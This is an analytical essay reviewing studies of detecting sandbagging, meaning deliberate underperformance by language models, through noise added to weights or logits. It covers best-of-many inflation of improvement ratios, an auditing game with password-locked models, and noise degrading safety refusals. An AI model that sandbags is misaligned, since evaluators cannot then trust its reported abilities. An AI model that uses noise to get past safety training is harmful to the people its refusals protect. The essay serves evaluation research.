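Some of RandOpt's gains came only from better formatting. On GSM8K, the scoring program accepts an answer only if it comes after a specific marker. RandOpt brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 86.7 per cent. Of that, 19.0 points came from questions where the original model had found the right number but written it in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from questions where it had got the mathematics wrong. A model that formats its answers badly can therefore improve under noise and appear to have been sandbagging.

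This may also be one reason the models in the study by Tice and colleagues improved so little under standard conditions. Most of the tests required a single-letter answer, which leaves less room for formatting errors. Tice and colleagues also drew fewer noisy versions and did not combine them by voting. Their assumption seems to have held fairly well on those tests, but it doesn't hold for language models in general.

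Gan and Isola also reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. After training on several kinds of curve, the network often continued a straight line badly, and some noisy copies did better. After training only on straight lines, its predictions were nearly perfect and noise could not improve them. So the assumption is correct for a network that has reached its limit on a task, but a pretrained model may be well below its limit on many tasks without concealing anything.

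### Where the improvement comes from

The name "thicket" suggests that many of the weight settings near a large model's own are hidden experts. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. They drew a random number for each token in the vocabulary and added the same number to that token's logit at every step and for every question. Each set of random numbers replaced one noisy copy, and the selection and voting procedures stayed the same.

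A fixed preference of this kind can correct a systematic mistake. Suppose a model tends to write "Answer", which has a logit of 5.0, where the grading program requires a different marker, which has a logit of 4.8. Adding 0.3 to the required marker's logit corrects the format in every such case and leaves the model's arithmetic unchanged.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 63.3 per cent without added noise, 74.7 per cent with noise in the weights and 81.3 per cent with noise in the logits, using the same number of draws for each type of noise. In a larger comparison with 5,000 draws, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Perturbing a single block of layers recovered much of the gain on Countdown.

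Voting accounts for much of the improvement in strong models. When Dufour and colleagues sampled ordinary random answers from the unaltered OLMo model and took the most common one, it scored 77.7 per cent on the mathematics problems. If three versions are each right 60 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority is right

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

of the time, and a larger group does better still. Selection matters more in weak models, where too many of the unfiltered answers are wrong for a vote to help.

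A higher score may not reflect any skill at the task. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to sort chemical reactions into ten classes, sampling and voting scored at most 6.9 per cent, while adding noise to the weights and selecting among the noisy versions scored 24.9 per cent. But the noisy versions together chose the most common class for 76 per cent of the reactions, and always choosing that class would have scored 31.9 per cent.

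Dufour and colleagues argue that small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the logits. They tested this by comparing the actual effect of weight noise with a linear estimate of the change in the logits. At a standard deviation of 0.001, the estimate reproduced 89.7 per cent of the cases in which noise changed the most likely token. This fell to 47.2 per cent at 0.004 and 25.3 per cent at 0.006. The sweep by Tice and colleagues continues to 0.01, so the linear account probably fits only its lower end. Dufour and colleagues also tested no models with more than 7 billion weights, and they do not rule out useful structure in nearby weight settings.

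Neither study explains why specialists are common around some models and rare around others. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, propose that a pretrained model already has the necessary abilities and needs only a constant shift in its activations to use them. For each layer, they trained one list of numbers and added it to the activations for every input. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, about the same as the 74.5 per cent from LoRA, a standard method of fine-tuning through a small set of extra weights.

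They then scaled and rotated the trained pushes to see how precise a push has to be. For nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, a typical push kept at least half its effect when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its trained size, or when rotated by up to 50 degrees. Some behaviours tolerated much larger errors than others. If a wide range of pushes works, random noise is more likely to produce one of them.

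To check this, Gröger and colleagues drew 300 random weight changes for each model and behaviour, kept the best 20 and tested those on new examples. The search found a specialist in 17 per cent of the quarter of cases with the widest range of effective pushes, and in none of the quarter with the narrowest. In the eight models where the search succeeded at least once, the correlation between the width of the range and the number of specialists was 0.43. The explanation is therefore only partial, since the search usually failed even where the range was widest.

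The constant push and the random logit preferences are closely related. The output layer multiplies the last activations h by a matrix W, so adding a constant b to h changes the logits from Wh to Wh + Wb. Apart from the effects of normalisation, a constant push in the last layer is therefore a fixed preference for some tokens over others. In both accounts, the original model needed only a small change to give better answers. An improvement under noise shows this, but it doesn't explain why the model wasn't already giving those answers.

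### How the best of many scores inflates the ratio

The ratio can also rise when no noisy version is any better than the original. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of questions right in the long run, and noise changes only which ones. On a test of 30 questions, it gets 18 right on average. A particular noisy version has a probability of about 0.0015 of getting 26 or more right by luck. Among 500 independent versions, the probability that at least one does so is

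1 − (1 − 0.0015)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53.

The typical best score is therefore 26, which gives a ratio of 26/18, or 1.44. A longer test reduces the inflation.

| Questions | Average score | Typical best of 500 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 87% | 1.44 |
| 100 | 60% | 74% | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 65% | 1.08 |

The true inflation should be smaller, because the draws are correlated. Every noisy version answers the same questions, and versions with very little noise give almost the same answers as the original. If the 500 versions vary only as much as 20 independent ones would, the typical best score on 30 questions is 23 and the ratio is 1.28. Strong noise also harms most models, so many of the 500 versions are unlikely to produce the best score. Both effects help explain why the ratios under standard conditions stayed at or below 1.14.

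Tice and colleagues gave the standard and sandbagging versions the same number of draws, which controls for only part of the inflation because the two start from different scores. A model that already scores 80 per cent can improve by a factor of at most 1.25, whereas one that scores 10 per cent can improve by a factor of up to 10. A stricter control would be a weak model that scores as low as the sandbagging one but isn't sandbagging.

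Scores near zero make the ratio especially unstable. Suppose a model gets 5 per cent of answers right on average and takes a test of 30 questions. The best of 500 independent, equally accurate versions will typically get six right. If the original model gets two right, the ratio is 3. If it gets one right, the ratio is 6, and if it gets none right, the ratio is undefined. Even six correct answers is below the average of 7.5 that a model would get by choosing at random among four options.

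In RandOpt's results, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct improved 84-fold on Countdown and still failed more than nine puzzles in ten. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means that it scored less than 10 per cent without noise, because no model can score above 100. Such a low score on a four-choice test is already suspicious, since a model normally has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently. Noise that merely made the model choose at random would raise a score of 5 per cent to 25, a fivefold improvement that recovers no knowledge. Evaluators therefore need to report the scores as well as the ratio.

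Luck is a less likely explanation for Mistral Large's perfect scores. If each version solved two-thirds of the problems on average, the chance of at least one perfect score among 500 independent versions would be about 1 in 400. But 30 problems are too few to measure that average precisely. If the true average were 75 per cent, a model would still get 20 or fewer right about one time in five, and the chance of at least one perfect score among 500 versions would be about 1 in 12. Luck is much less likely to produce two perfect scores, unless the two versions had nearly the same noise. The developer's note is also absent from their reasoning, which is further evidence of a real change.

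Tice and colleagues also drew 100 sets of noise at a fixed strength and found that the best score kept rising with more draws. The best score can never fall as draws are added, so the rise alone is weak evidence that noise recovers hidden performance. A better check is to select a noisy version using one set of questions and test it on another. When Gröger and colleagues did this for GSM8K, only about a fifth of the selected versions still outperformed the original model.

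### An audit with concealed sandbaggers

A team led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined whether noise disrupts sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) before it disrupts ability. In the game described in Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one group prepared five models, some of them password-locked, and a second group tried to identify which were sandbagging. The second group classified one model correctly at first and two after it was allowed to train the models. It did not use noise during the game.

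Taylor and colleagues tried noise after they already knew the answers. They tested two password-locked models based on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, with and without the password.

| Condition | Average ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the model was sandbagging | 1.094 | 0.116 |
| Tasks on which it performed well | 1.038 | 0.076 |

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too small to help much in judging an individual case. If the ratios in each group followed a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the averages would catch about 60 per cent of the sandbagging cases and wrongly flag about 36 per cent of the others. Models that had only been told to underperform typically had a ratio of about 2, in line with the earlier study. Noise thus seems to disrupt obedience to a prompt much more readily than it disrupted these trained habits.

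The two password-locked models in the study by Tice and colleagues had improved much more, by factors of 3 and 5. Part of the difference may be that they had more lost performance to recover. Under the audit's rules, a sandbagging model had to lose only 10 percentage points on one task. Fully restoring a model that has fallen from 70 to 60 per cent gives a ratio of 1.17, while fully restoring one that has fallen from 70 to 14 per cent gives a ratio of 5. The models, tasks and noise also differed, so comparing the two studies does not establish the cause.

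Taylor and colleagues concluded that noise can sometimes reveal that a model could perform better, but does not distinguish sandbagging from innocent underperformance. This agrees with the results on thickets. Whether noise improves a model is unreliable evidence about sandbagging, because noise may fail to improve a sandbagging model and may improve one that was merely using the wrong format.

In the audit, further training was much more effective than noise. A single correct worked answer from a task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance on that task. But training had a similar weakness to noise, because it sometimes improved the other models too. That may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know how well a model can perform, but one who suspects deception needs to know why the model was underperforming.

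The password-locked models are also imperfect substitutes for a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal. Their training gave them a habit of underperforming, perhaps without representing it as deliberate. Taylor and colleagues place them somewhere between models whose abilities nobody has fully drawn out and models that scheme. A model that had to reason its way to each wrong answer might be easier to disrupt with noise, as Mistral Large was, or it might withstand the noise in ways that a habit cannot.

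### Noise and safety training

Noise that disrupts trained underperformance might also disrupt safety training. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added random noise to the activations of several open models, and most of the models then gave harmful answers to harmful requests more often. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the general structure of a model's step-by-step reasoning largely survived the noise. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that safety training is fragile because it comes late and only slightly changes what the model learned in pretraining.

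The safety and reasoning experiments are hard to compare because they used different models and scoring methods. An automatic classifier judged whether answers were harmful. It may have mistaken some incoherent text for harmful text, although the researchers checked answers by hand and avoided noise strong enough to make the models incoherent. For reasoning, they read the solutions and judged whether the main steps were still there. Unlike refusal, which either happens or doesn't, reasoning can partly survive, because a solution can keep its structure but reach the wrong number.

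The reasoning model looked less robust when the researchers scored it by its final answers. Without noise it solved four of 15 competition problems. It averaged 4.2 with moderate noise and 0.8 with stronger noise, the latter a drop of 80 per cent from the noiseless score. Fifteen problems are too few to detect a modest decline. How robust the model looks therefore depends partly on whether one counts recognisable steps or correct answers.

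The choice of noise levels may also have exaggerated the contrast. For each model, Shahani and Scheutz looked for levels that changed the score significantly but left the text readable. This is a reasonable way to test whether safety training can fail before the text becomes unreadable, but it gives a poor estimate of how easily safety training fails, because it selects noise levels that change the score.

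The reasoning experiment complicates the idea that later training is fragile. It used a Llama model that developers had fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The model's habit of reasoning at length therefore came from later training, like safety training, yet the habit survived moderate noise. If safety training really is more fragile, its timing cannot be the whole explanation.

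Qwen2.5 was another exception. As the noise increased, it went straight from refusing harmful requests to producing incoherent text or nothing at all. Shahani and Scheutz suspect that reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless answers had built caution more deeply into the model. But Qwen2.5 also differed from its more fragile predecessor in architecture and had trained on 18 trillion tokens instead of 7 trillion, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

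In a third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned copies of a small Gemma model on school mathematics for different lengths of time. Copies trained for longer scored higher when there was little noise, but under strong noise all the copies scored about equally. This suggests that longer fine-tuning does not make a skill more robust. However, strong noise can push every score towards the bottom of the scale, so the copies could score alike even if their robustness differed. The experiment also did not compare the new skill with one learned in pretraining.

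An experimenter could test whether later training is inherently less robust by training two copies of a model on the same two behaviours in opposite orders. Both copies would need to perform equally well on each behaviour before the experimenter adds noise, and the noise and scoring would need to be the same for both. If later training is less robust, the behaviour trained second should fail first in each copy. If the same behaviour fails first in both, the difference comes from the behaviour itself or from how it is measured.
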